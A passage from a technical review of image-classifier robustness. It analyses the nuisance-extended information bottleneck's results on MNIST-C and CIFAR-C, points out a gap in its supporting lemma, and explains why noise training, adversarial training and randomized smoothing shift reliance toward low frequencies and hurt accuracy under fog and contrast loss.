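The last term rewards the two codes for jointly determining the image, and the third penalizes label information in z_n. If the codes must preserve every cue and z_n can't hold any, all the cues have to be in z. The penalty β is still needed because, without it, the encoder could put the whole image into z and leave z_n empty. When Jeong and colleagues set β to zero on CIFAR-10, most of the information went into z.

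An earlier method, DisenIB (Pan and colleagues, 2021), also has a nuisance code, but it trains z_n to determine the image together with the true label instead of with z. Under that objective, z can hold a single shortcut and still be optimal, because the label makes up for whatever z lacks.

### The training losses

Nobody can compute these mutual informations exactly for images, so Jeong and colleagues replace each term with a loss that a neural network can minimize. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate of z and z_n, then samples the codes from the distributions these define. In the convolutional version, the encoder derives the codes from the mean and variance of each feature channel at several depths. The early layers retain fine detail that reconstruction needs and that a classifier's later layers tend to discard.

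The first part of the loss is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which penalizes a low predicted probability for the correct label. The second part, weighted by β, encourages compression by penalizing departures of z from a standard Gaussian distribution. Together they approximate the original bottleneck objective.

**Reconstruction.** A decoder g rebuilds the image from both codes, with the loss

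‖x − g(z, z_n)‖² / ‖x‖²

This is the squared error as a share of the image's own energy. It makes the codes keep enough information to redraw the picture.

A small network learns to predict the label from the nuisance representation z_n, while the encoder learns to make that network's output uniform, at 10% for each digit. If a well-trained predictor does no better than chance, z_n should contain little information about the label.

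**Independence.** Another network learns to distinguish the encoder's pairs (z, z_n) from samples from a Gaussian with independent coordinates. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, and if it succeeds, z and z_n are independent.

Jeong and colleagues weight the reconstruction loss by α = 10 and use β = 0.0001. For convolutional encoders, they add a further adversarial loss that compares the feature statistics of the image with those of its reconstruction. They remove the losses one at a time to see which matter. The scores below are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with random translation as the only augmentation.

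| Training | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 5.71 | 26.1 |
| All losses | 7.07 | 23.3 |
| Without reconstruction | 8.29 | 29.2 |
| Without feature comparison | 7.95 | 28.6 |
| Without nuisance | 8.01 | 24.1 |
| Without independence | 7.31 | 22.4 |

Without either of the two losses that tie the codes to the image, the network does worse on corrupted images than one with ordinary training. The nuisance loss contributes less than a point. Removing the independence loss slightly lowers corruption error, although the theory behind the method requires independence. Raising β to 0.01 increases corruption error to 26.3%, about the same as with cross-entropy alone.

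### Errors on MNIST-C

For the digit experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on clean MNIST images with random translation. The network uses batch normalization, which rescales features using a mean and variance estimated in training and normally held fixed at test time. They compared their objective (NIB) with cross-entropy, DisenIB and four other bottleneck methods. VIB, the variational bottleneck, uses only the classification and compression losses. NLIB, the nonlinear bottleneck, estimates the compression term differently, and the "squared" versions of both penalize the square of that term.

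The table gives error in percent, so lower is better. The means in the last row cover the 15 corruptions without the clean images.

| Test set | Cross-entropy | VIB | Squared VIB | NLIB | Squared NLIB | DisenIB | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 3.19 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| **Brightness** | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.7 |
| **Fog** | 88.7 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
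| **Stripe** | 76.6 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 72.4 | 74.3 | 82.0 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| Glass blur | 60.3 | 73.8 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 56.4 | 44.0 |
| Motion blur | 46.5 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 50.4 | 27.1 |
| Canny edges | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 41.8 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 25.9 |
| Spatter | 27.3 | 28.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 | 32.4 | 20.1 | 16.4 |
| Zigzag | 27.3 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 36.2 | 27.4 | 33.9 |
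| Dotted line | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.91 | 8.97 | 9.69 | 4.75 | 4.14 |
| Rotate | 4.80 | 5.85 | 5.74 | 7.06 | 9.21 | 4.84 | 4.82 |
| Shot noise | 4.69 | 4.52 | 4.32 | 7.13 | 9.90 | 4.60 | 3.71 |
| Scale | 2.97 | 2.84 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 6.19 | 2.04 | 3.15 |
| Translate | 2.45 | 2.15 | 2.43 | 3.28 | 6.43 | 2.01 | 0.88 |
| Shear | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 4.25 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Mean of 15 | 36.7 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 31.7 |

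Compared with cross-entropy, the nuisance-extended objective lowers the error by about 21 points on impulse noise, 16 on glass blur and 19 on motion blur. It also removes about 40% of the errors on Canny edges and spatter. The published average errors are 34.5% for cross-entropy and 29.8% for the nuisance-extended objective, and they appear to include the clean images as a sixteenth condition.

The mean error falls from 24.8% to 17.8% on 12 of the 15 corruptions, but rises from 84.7% to 87.1% on the other three, which are brightness, fog and stripe. As a result, these three low-frequency corruptions account for 55% of the new network's total error, up from 46% of the cross-entropy network's.

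Spatial frequency doesn't explain every row. Error on zigzag, which draws thin bright lines over the digit, rises from 27.3% to 33.9%. The extra lines resemble pen strokes, so they might more easily mislead a network that keeps every stroke-like cue, though Jeong and colleagues don't examine this.

The other bottleneck methods also leave these corruptions unsolved, with errors of at least 86.9% on brightness, 88.5% on fog and 72.4% on stripe. The methods that only compress also have higher mean errors than cross-entropy, as expected if compression discards redundant cues. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the variational bottleneck did slightly better than cross-entropy.

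Other networks have avoided these failures on MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer's plain network classified 97.3% of the brightened digits correctly, and the difference between the two baselines probably comes from how each network processes intensity. The seven smoothed classifiers in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), which take a majority vote over noisy copies of each digit, were 76.8% to 94.0% accurate on stripe but only 24.8% to 62.2% accurate on fog.

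### A possible collapse to one digit

The 88.7% error may come from a network that labels every image "1". *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) lists 1,135 ones among the 10,000 MNIST test images. A classifier that always answers "1" would get the other 8,865 wrong, for an error of 88.65%, which rounds to 88.7%. The cross-entropy network has this error on both brightness and fog, and the same figure occurs five times among the table's 14 brightness and fog scores.

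Random guessing explains the 88.7% error less well. A classifier that guessed uniformly at random among the ten digits would have an expected error of 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a test set of this size. The 88.7% error is more than four standard deviations below that.

The evidence that the nuisance-extended network always predicts the same digit is weaker. Its 89.7% error matches that of always predicting "2", since the test set contains 1,032 twos, but always predicting "7" would give the same rounded figure, with 1,028 sevens. The error is also within one standard deviation of random guessing.

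This calculation from published error rates only suggests a collapse to one class, because a network could also reach 88.7% error by spreading its answers over several digits and getting a few of each right. The networks' predictions would show which happened, but Jeong and colleagues don't report them.

If the networks did collapse, the rise from 88.7% to 89.7% doesn't mean the new objective made brightness harder. Switching from always predicting "1" to always predicting "2" adds a point of error without changing how much the network recognizes. And if the new objective helped only with brightness steps smaller than the benchmark's, the table would show no improvement.

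On stripe, the networks do better than chance, so the increase in error from 76.6% to 82.0% might be a real loss. However, Faller and Martin found large differences on stripe between copies of one small network, so a gap of 5 points is hard to interpret without repeated runs, and Jeong and colleagues give only one figure for each method. Their table supports the claim that the objective did not improve results on these three corruptions, but not the claim that it made them worse.

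### What the lemma requires

Jeong and colleagues support their objective with a lemma about ẑ and ẑ_n, the codes of a corrupted image. If four conditions hold, I(ẑ; y) = I(x; y), so ẑ contains as much information about the label y as the clean image x does.

| Condition | Meaning | Related training loss |
|---|---|---|
| I(x̂; y) = I(x; y) | The corruption removes no label information | None |
| H(x̂ given ẑ, ẑ_n) = 0 | The two codes together determine the corrupted image | Reconstruction |
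| I(ẑ_n; y) = 0 | The nuisance code contains no label information | Nuisance |
| ẑ independent of ẑ_n | Neither code gives information about the other | Independence |

(H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty.)

The proof begins with the corrupted image, which by the first condition has all the label information. By the second, the two codes have it between them, so I(x; y) = I(ẑ, ẑ_n; y). This splits into the information in ẑ_n, plus the information that ẑ adds for someone who already knows ẑ_n:

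I(ẑ, ẑ_n; y) = I(ẑ_n; y) + I(ẑ; y given ẑ_n)

The third condition makes the first part zero. The proof then replaces the second part with I(ẑ; y), the information in ẑ alone.

That last step needs a stronger condition than the lemma provides. Let ẑ and ẑ_n be two independent fair coin tosses, let the image consist of both results, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. All four conditions hold and the image determines the label, but ẑ alone gives no information about the label. The lemma becomes correct if ẑ_n must be independent of ẑ and y jointly, not just of each separately.

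This gap probably matters little on clean digits, because the classification loss trains z directly to predict the label and the error is only 0.72%. A more serious problem is that the last three conditions concern corrupted images, while the training losses are computed on clean ones. Even if the decoder redraws white digits on black almost perfectly, the codes of a digit on grey may not determine that image, and its nuisance code may contain label information.

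The first condition nearly holds for brightness, since Mu and Gilmer's plain network recognized almost all the brightened digits. One of the other conditions is more likely to fail, but Jeong and colleagues don't measure them on brightened images. They do check the nuisance code by swapping it between uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. With DisenIB, the swap can completely change the reconstructed image, which suggests that its nuisance code holds information about the label. Jeong and colleagues' own method addresses this problem on uncorrupted images.

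Even if all the conditions held, the network could still misclassify every brightened digit, because the lemma is about information, not accuracy. Suppose brightening moved every z by the same large amount in the same direction. No label information would be lost, since subtracting the shift would restore the original codes. But the final layer was trained on the original codes, and it might assign every shifted one to the same digit. One could test this by freezing the encoder and retraining only the final layer on brightened digits. High accuracy would mean the codes had kept the label information, while low accuracy would suggest a problem in the encoder.

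The training data may explain why brightening disrupts the codes. Overall intensity in clean MNIST images varies only with the amount of ink. The background is always black, so the decoder can draw it without information from the codes, and the reconstruction loss does not train z_n to represent its brightness. Training therefore does not determine how z responds when the background turns grey. The codes do have to represent slant and thickness, because these differ from digit to digit. This explanation is inferred from the objective and the dataset, and Jeong and colleagues do not report it.

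Missing variation in the training data does not seem to fully explain the failures on brightness and stripe. Clean MNIST also contains no impulse noise or motion blur, yet the objective lowered the error on both by about 20 points. For the explanation to hold, missing variation would have to matter more for broad changes than for fine ones. That could be true, because a brightness step moves almost the whole background together while impulse noise leaves many pixels untouched, but the MNIST-C experiment can't separate this explanation from others.

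### A reconstruction loss that separates luminance from structure

Photographs provide a useful comparison because their overall intensity varies in the training data. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues compared the squared-error reconstruction loss with one based on structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. The measure compares the original and the reconstruction within small windows and calculates two scores:

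S₁ = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)

S₂ = (2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)

The subscripts x and y stand for the original and the reconstruction, so y is not the label. S₁ compares luminance, measured by the mean intensities μ. S₂ compares the patterns around those means, using the variances σₓ² and σᵧ² and the covariance σₓᵧ. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The loss is 2 − S₁ − S₂, averaged over the windows.

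If the reconstruction is uniformly too bright, with a window mean of 0.6 instead of 0.4, S₁ falls to 0.92 and S₂ stays at 1. If the mean is right but the contrast is halved, S₁ stays at 1 and S₂ falls to about 0.8. Squared error combines both mistakes into one number, dominated by whichever changes the pixel values more. S₂ also measures mismatch relative to the contrast within the window, so faint texture counts about as much as strong texture, provided the faint texture's variance is well above c₂.

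| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, squared error | CIFAR-10-C, luminance and structure | CIFAR-100-C, squared error | CIFAR-100-C, luminance and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness** | 6.3 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| **Fog** | 11.0 | 9.6 | 35.2 | 34.1 |
| **Contrast** | 11.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 31.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 20.0 | 17.8 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Glass blur | 18.3 | 19.7 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Pixelate | 13.4 | 14.3 | 36.2 | 34.5 |
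| Mean of 15 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 36.9 | 35.8 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the new loss removes 27% of the errors under reduced contrast and 13% of those under fog, while errors on glass blur and pixelation rise. Two other results count against reading this as a trade of fine-detail robustness for low-frequency robustness. Errors also fall on Gaussian noise, which is high-frequency, and on CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding test for photographs in 100 classes, they fall on every corruption, including glass blur.

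The choice of reconstruction loss evidently affects low-frequency robustness, even with the same architecture and data. The size of the effect is less certain, because there are no repeated runs. S₂ plausibly helps by making the codes represent faint patterns accurately, which would matter once contrast loss has made every pattern faint. Jeong and colleagues conclude more generally that a loss closer to human perception might make the model less biased towards spurious features.

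The low error under brightness is weaker evidence that natural variation in photographs solves the problem, because these transformers also trained with RandAugment, a set of random image changes whose standard operations include brightness and contrast adjustments. Both versions of the loss were used with RandAugment, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may explain why both do well. The nuisance-extended objective lowers the mean CIFAR-10-C error from 16.0% to 12.3%, but Jeong and colleagues don't give the cross-entropy baseline's error on each corruption, so we don't know how much of that gain comes from fog or contrast.

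The luminance-and-structure loss was much harder to minimize with convolutional networks, so Jeong and colleagues kept the squared error for them. The MNIST-C results therefore don't show what the new loss would do for digits. If missing variation is the cause, the new loss would do little by itself, because the codes still wouldn't need to represent a background that is always black, even with a better measure of luminance errors.

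Newer work doesn't settle the question. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) introduces a bottleneck method for training data with wrong labels, which is a different problem. *RECAP* reports scores on the other dataset called MNIST-C.

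## Why training against noise shifts reliance to low frequencies

Noise training, adversarial training and randomized smoothing aim to make a classifier respond less to small changes in pixel values, which is a narrower aim than that of Jeong and colleagues' objective. On photographs, such training tends to make the classifier depend more on low-frequency patterns, because they are strong enough to stand out from the noise. That reliance can reduce its accuracy in fog or at low contrast.

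### Three limits on sensitivity

Noise training adds Gaussian noise to the training images and keeps their labels. For each training step on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues drew the noise's standard deviation at random between 0 and 0.1.

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change within a size limit ε and trains on the result. The network's weights θ minimize the average, over the training images x and their labels y, of

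max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where δ is the change and ℓ is the classification loss. Projected gradient descent approximates the worst δ. Experiments on CIFAR-10 often limit the change in each pixel to 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white.

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels for many noisy copies of an image. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then no further change to the image can alter the answer if its L2 norm is below

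r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This r is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it is 0.58. The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, which is no help if the answer was wrong to begin with. In practice the underlying classifier also needs noise training, because an ordinary one labels noisy copies poorly.

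A linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, shows what the three methods have in common. Let ‖w‖ be the L2 norm of the weights. Pixel noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. An attack with L2 norm ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖. The certified radius is the score divided by ‖w‖. All three methods therefore favour low sensitivity per unit of pixel change, regardless of which changes are likely in practice.

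### A classifier with two features

Suppose we summarize each image by two features, the strength of a low-frequency pattern and the strength of a high-frequency one. The label y is +1 or −1. Each feature equals yμ plus Gaussian variation with variance v, so μ measures how far the feature separates the classes and v how much it varies within a class. If the features vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each one in proportion to its μ/v.

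Pixel noise with variance σ² adds the same variance to both features, provided we scale each pattern to an L2 norm of 1. The best weight becomes

μ / (v + σ²)

Suppose the low-frequency feature has μ = 3 and v = 4, and the high-frequency feature has μ = 0.5 and v = 0.05. The high-frequency feature separates the classes by a small but very consistent distance. The margin below is the score of an average example, found by multiplying each feature's weight by its μ and adding the results.

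| | Ordinary training | Training with noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the low-frequency feature | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Weight on the high-frequency feature | 10 | 0.48 |
| Margin | 7.25 | 2.04 |
| Low-frequency share of the margin | 31% | 88% |
| Low-frequency shift that flips an average example | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| High-frequency shift that flips it | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Smallest shift in any direction that flips it | 0.7 | 2.7 |
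| Error on clean examples | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Error with noise of variance 1 | 24% | 7.7% |

The noise variance is small compared with the low-frequency feature's variance, so that feature keeps 80% of its weight. The noise variance is 20 times the high-frequency feature's variance, so the high-frequency feature keeps less than 5% of its weight. The noise-trained classifier is more robust by the standards of adversarial training and smoothing, since the smallest change that can flip its classification of an average example has nearly quadrupled. But a low-frequency change now needs to be only about a third as large as before to flip the classification.

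If a change in lighting adds 5 to the low-frequency feature of every example, the ordinary classifier still labels 95% of them correctly, while the noise-trained one labels 61% correctly. Nearly all the errors are in class −1, because the shift pushes every example towards the label +1.

The formula contains variances but no frequencies, so if we exchanged the two features' values, noise training would shift reliance to the high-frequency feature instead. We predict a shift to low frequencies because photographs vary most there and we assume that this variation also separates the classes. Average brightness may be an exception. It varies a great deal between photographs, but if it is only weakly related to the label, its μ is close to zero and it gets little weight with or without noise.

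The model also leaves out nonlinearity. Losing contrast multiplies both features by the same factor, which cannot change the sign of the score, so this classifier never fails under contrast loss. Real networks do, and explaining their failures requires a further mechanism.

In a linear classifier, noise training has the same effect as L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared weights. This equivalence does not hold in deep networks. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that L2 regularization biased a network towards low frequencies and helped it with low-resolution images, but made it degrade faster than the baseline under Gaussian noise. It suggests that the regularized network lacked redundant features to fall back on. A low-frequency bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to noise.

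### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies networks are sensitive to by adding one ripple at a time to the test images. Each ripple had a pair of frequencies (u, v), a fixed L2 norm and a random sign, and they treated each colour channel independently. They then plotted the error rate for each pair as a coloured point at (u, v), with the lowest frequencies in the centre, to make a Fourier heat map.

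On CIFAR-10, each added wave had a norm of 4, and each point on the map is an average over 1,000 images. If that norm applies to each 32×32 channel, the flat wave at the centre of the map changes every pixel by 0.125, while most other waves peak at about 0.18. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies, but they also shrank the region with few errors around the centre, where frequencies are lowest.

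Yin and colleagues found the same pattern for noise training on ImageNet, where they tested ripples with a norm of 15.7 on the entire validation set. Some of these ripples cut accuracy to below 30%.

Attacks show a similar shift. Yin and colleagues found that projected gradient descent attacks on an ordinary network spread their energy across all frequencies, while attacks on an adversarially trained network had more energy at low frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) later separated adversarial images into frequency bands. The middle and high bands did most of the damage to ordinary models, while the low and middle bands did most of the damage to adversarially trained ones.

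However, how much a model relies on high frequencies before robust training differs between datasets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that attacks on an ordinary ImageNet transformer had less high-frequency content than attacks on the corresponding CIFAR-10 model. When a model already relies less on high frequencies, robust training has less of that reliance to remove.

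The change also appears inside the network. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, measured the high-frequency content of every layer's output in two 18-layer residual networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. It was lower overall in the adversarially trained network.

### Accuracy on corrupted photographs

Yin and colleagues evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10-C to see whether these sensitivities carry over to realistic corruptions. They also trained one network with a high-pass filter in front and another with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Each corruption score is an average over five severities.

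| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| **Brightness** | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| **Fog** | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| **Contrast** | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
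| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Mean of 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 |

Noise training raises accuracy on shot noise by about 25 points but lowers it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The low-pass filter, which forces a network to use low frequencies without adding noise, also lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. This supports the frequency explanation, because the two methods have little else in common.

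Brightness does not fit the pattern. The adversarially trained network scores 87.1% on brightened images, only 0.2 points below its 87.3% on clean ones. The noise-trained network loses 1.3 points, the same as the ordinary network. This agrees with the two-feature model if average brightness carries little information about what a photograph shows.

The case against adversarial training is also weaker for contrast once clean accuracy is taken into account. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 9 points below the ordinary network's, but it loses 10 points under reduced contrast while the ordinary network loses 14. Only fog clearly lowers its accuracy more than the ordinary network's, by 15 points against 6. Other adversarially trained networks do much worse on contrast. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast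 level from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Mean corruption error can hide these distinctions. Adversarial training raises mean accuracy by almost 4 points, but it also worsens mean corruption error from the ordinary network's 100 to 108. On brightness, the adversarially trained network makes 2.6 times as many errors as the ordinary one, and nearly all the extra errors come from its lower clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. The high-pass filter had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, while lowering it on Gaussian noise to 39.8%. Clean accuracy changed by only about a point, so the gain on fog did not require a better network overall. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter did not improve accuracy on any of the 15 corruptions.

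A newer result suggests that noise training need not harm low-frequency robustness. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trains DINOv2, a vision model that learns without labels, on images with Gaussian noise added to patches. This made the model more robust to noise, and its accuracy also appears to have risen slightly on fog (from 38.4% to 40.2%) and contrast (from 45.8% to 47.8%). One possible reason is that fine detail remains usable outside the noisy patches, so the model is less likely to learn to ignore it.

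### Certified radii in fog

Randomized smoothing offers guarantees that ordinary adversarial training lacks, but fog and reduced contrast greatly weaken them. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) computed the certified radius around corrupted images instead of clean ones and averaged it over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. They trained and certified the models using noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

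| Average certified radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| **Brightness** | 0.439 | 0.419 |
| **Snow** | 0.394 | 0.148 |
| **Frost** | 0.347 | 0.170 |
| **Fog** | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| **Contrast** | 0.137 | 0.027 |
| Glass blur | 0.346 | 0.227 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.342 |

On CIFAR-10, fog reduces the average radius by 59% and contrast loss reduces it by 70%. Frost reduces it by 25%, about the same as glass blur, which isn't a low-frequency corruption. On ImageNet, fog reduces the radius to 2% of its clean value.

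Sun and colleagues classify brightness, snow, frost, fog and contrast as low-frequency corruptions, and report a mean CIFAR-10 radius of 0.301 for the group. Their middle-frequency group, made up of blurs and elastic distortion, averages 0.353. Without fog and contrast, the low-frequency group would average 0.393. Its low score therefore comes entirely from these two corruptions, which both reduce the contrast of the original picture.

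Contrast loss would shrink certified radii even if frequency didn't matter. For example, a linear classifier's boundary might pass through a plain grey image. Halving a picture's contrast would then halve its distance from the boundary, and so its certified radius, without changing its label. Sun and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too difficult, because other robust models keep high accuracy on them. That accuracy shows the labels are recoverable, but it doesn't separate the effect of lost contrast from that of a harmful frequency bias. Lost contrast can't explain everything, because fog would have to remove 98% of the contrast to account for the ImageNet result by itself.

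More elaborate training helped only a little. MACER, which trains directly for a larger certified radius, raised the radius on CIFAR-10 to 0.539 for clean images and 0.232 for images with fog, so fog still reduced it by 57%.

The weakness also appears when networks are certified with interval bound propagation instead of smoothing. This method calculates, layer by layer, how far a network's outputs can move when its input changes by a limited amount. When Sun and colleagues used it on an 18-layer residual network, the network classified 39.1% of clean images correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.25. The share was 37.0% under high-frequency corruptions and 24.9% under low-frequency ones.

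### Setting the frequency bias directly

Noise training changes more than which frequencies a network uses, so its results alone cannot establish that frequency is the cause. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) instead changed the network's frequency bias through the Jacobian, by which they mean the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. This gradient shows how much each pixel affects the loss.

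They take the Fourier transform of this map. For one row of magnitudes M₁, …, M_l, ordered from low to high frequency, the bias is

B = M₁^α₁ · M₂^α₂ · … · M_l^α_l

where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. With three frequencies, B is simply M₁/M₃. Doubling every magnitude leaves B unchanged, so it measures the balance between frequencies and ignores the overall sensitivity. For a whole image, they add up B over all rows and columns. They then subtract a small multiple of log B from the training loss to favour low frequencies, or add it to favour high ones.

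The effects were clearest when they combined this term with single-step adversarial training, which builds each attack from one gradient step. The middle three columns below differ only in the Jacobian term and, in one case, the learning settings used with it.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Single-step, high-frequency bias | Single-step | Single-step, low-frequency bias | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
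| Clean | 93.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| **Brightness** | 91.6 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| **Fog** | 86.2 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| **Contrast** | 75.1 | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| Impulse noise | 56.5 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

Favouring high frequencies raises accuracy on fog and contrast but lowers it on noise, and favouring low frequencies does the reverse.

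The high-frequency half of the experiment is the better evidence. Accuracy rose by 4 points on fog and 7 points on contrast even though clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points, but the reported uncertainty is large, at 3 to 4 points on each score. In the low-frequency half, clean accuracy fell by almost 5 points, which explains most of the 6-point loss on fog and is more than enough to explain the 2-point loss on contrast.

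The low-frequency term also changed the network's adversarial robustness, which confounds its effect on corruption scores. Single-step training had failed against stronger attacks, with 0.01% accuracy against projected gradient descent. Adding the term raised this to 46%, close to the 50% of multi-step training. The network then behaved much like a properly trained robust model, and that overall change could explain its new corruption scores. When the same term was added to ordinary training, accuracy rose by 6 points on Gaussian noise, fell by less than 2 on contrast, and barely changed on fog.

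Newer experiments with other methods suggest the same thing. A regularizer in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) encourages a network to use low frequencies. It slightly raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but lowered accuracy on fog from 70.8% to 68.8% and on contrast from 53.8% to 52.6%. Another method in the same comparison gained about 14 points on noise but appears to have lost 6 on fog and 4 on contrast.

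Networks can also learn to rely on low frequencies without robust training, when a dataset contains misleading broad patterns. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied 50-layer residual networks on tasks where the label depends on fine texture. Fog at the mildest severity lowered accuracy by up to 70%, which the paper attributes to low-frequency shortcuts. Removing low-frequency components improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

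Experiments that impose a bias by filtering may understate its effects. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) warns that networks use any predictive cues a filter leaves behind. It instead scrambles the phases of the unwanted frequencies, which preserves their strength but moves their crests, so they mislead a network that still relies on them.

### Whether size explains the failures

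The most serious rival explanation is that fog and contrast loss are larger than the changes these methods prepare a network for. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a uniform shift of 0.1 has an L2 norm of 0.1 · √3,072, or about 5.5. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. Those settings cap the certified radius on CIFAR-10 at about 0.95, even if every copy gets the same label. A uniform shift with that norm changes each pixel by 0.017, or about 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so no certificate around the clean image could cover a plainly visible change in brightness.

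Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows uniform shifts of up to 0.03, which is smaller than the mildest brightness step in YAMLE's settings.

Noise training exposes the network to almost no uniform brightening. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same norm as a uniform shift of 0.1, about 5.5, but the noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions. Along the single direction that corresponds to uniform brightening, the noise typically moves the image by only 0.1, while the uniform shift moves it 55 times as far.

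Size can therefore explain why these methods fail to help with broad changes, but not why they increase errors on some of them. Yin and colleagues tested this by filtering random noise to a chosen range of frequencies and scaling it to a norm of 8. When the noise contained only the flat wave and ripples of at most one cycle in each direction, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. When the noise was high-frequency, the two robust networks did far better. All the noise had the same norm, so the reversal must come from frequency.

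In the same tests, the ordinary network is most robust to the lowest frequencies when all perturbations have equal norm, so low frequencies aren't inherently difficult. Fog and contrast loss harm it either because the benchmark applies them in large amounts or because they change the image in ways that adding a low-frequency pattern doesn't. Training on noise with fog's spectrum made a network less accurate on fog itself, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

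In some recent multimodal models, the frequency of noise also affects accuracy when its size is held constant. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured which frequencies two models detect most easily, then added noise of constant variance to one frequency band at a time. Each model's accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands it detected most easily.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise changed the answers of vision-language models about equally often, averaged over 400 samples. This is compatible with the previous finding if broad bands average over narrow peaks in sensitivity. Still, both results suggest that the difference between ordinary and noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks is a poor guide to models trained on large collections of images and text.

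### Thresholds on handwritten digits

Adversarially trained digit classifiers may fail on brightness because of the mid-grey threshold that Mu and Gilmer mention, which is unrelated to frequency. Almost every pixel in a clean MNIST image is close to 0 or 1. If the first layers of a network turn every value below 0.5 into 0 and every value above it into 1, they erase any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.5. Adversarial training favors this solution because it barely reduces accuracy on clean digits.

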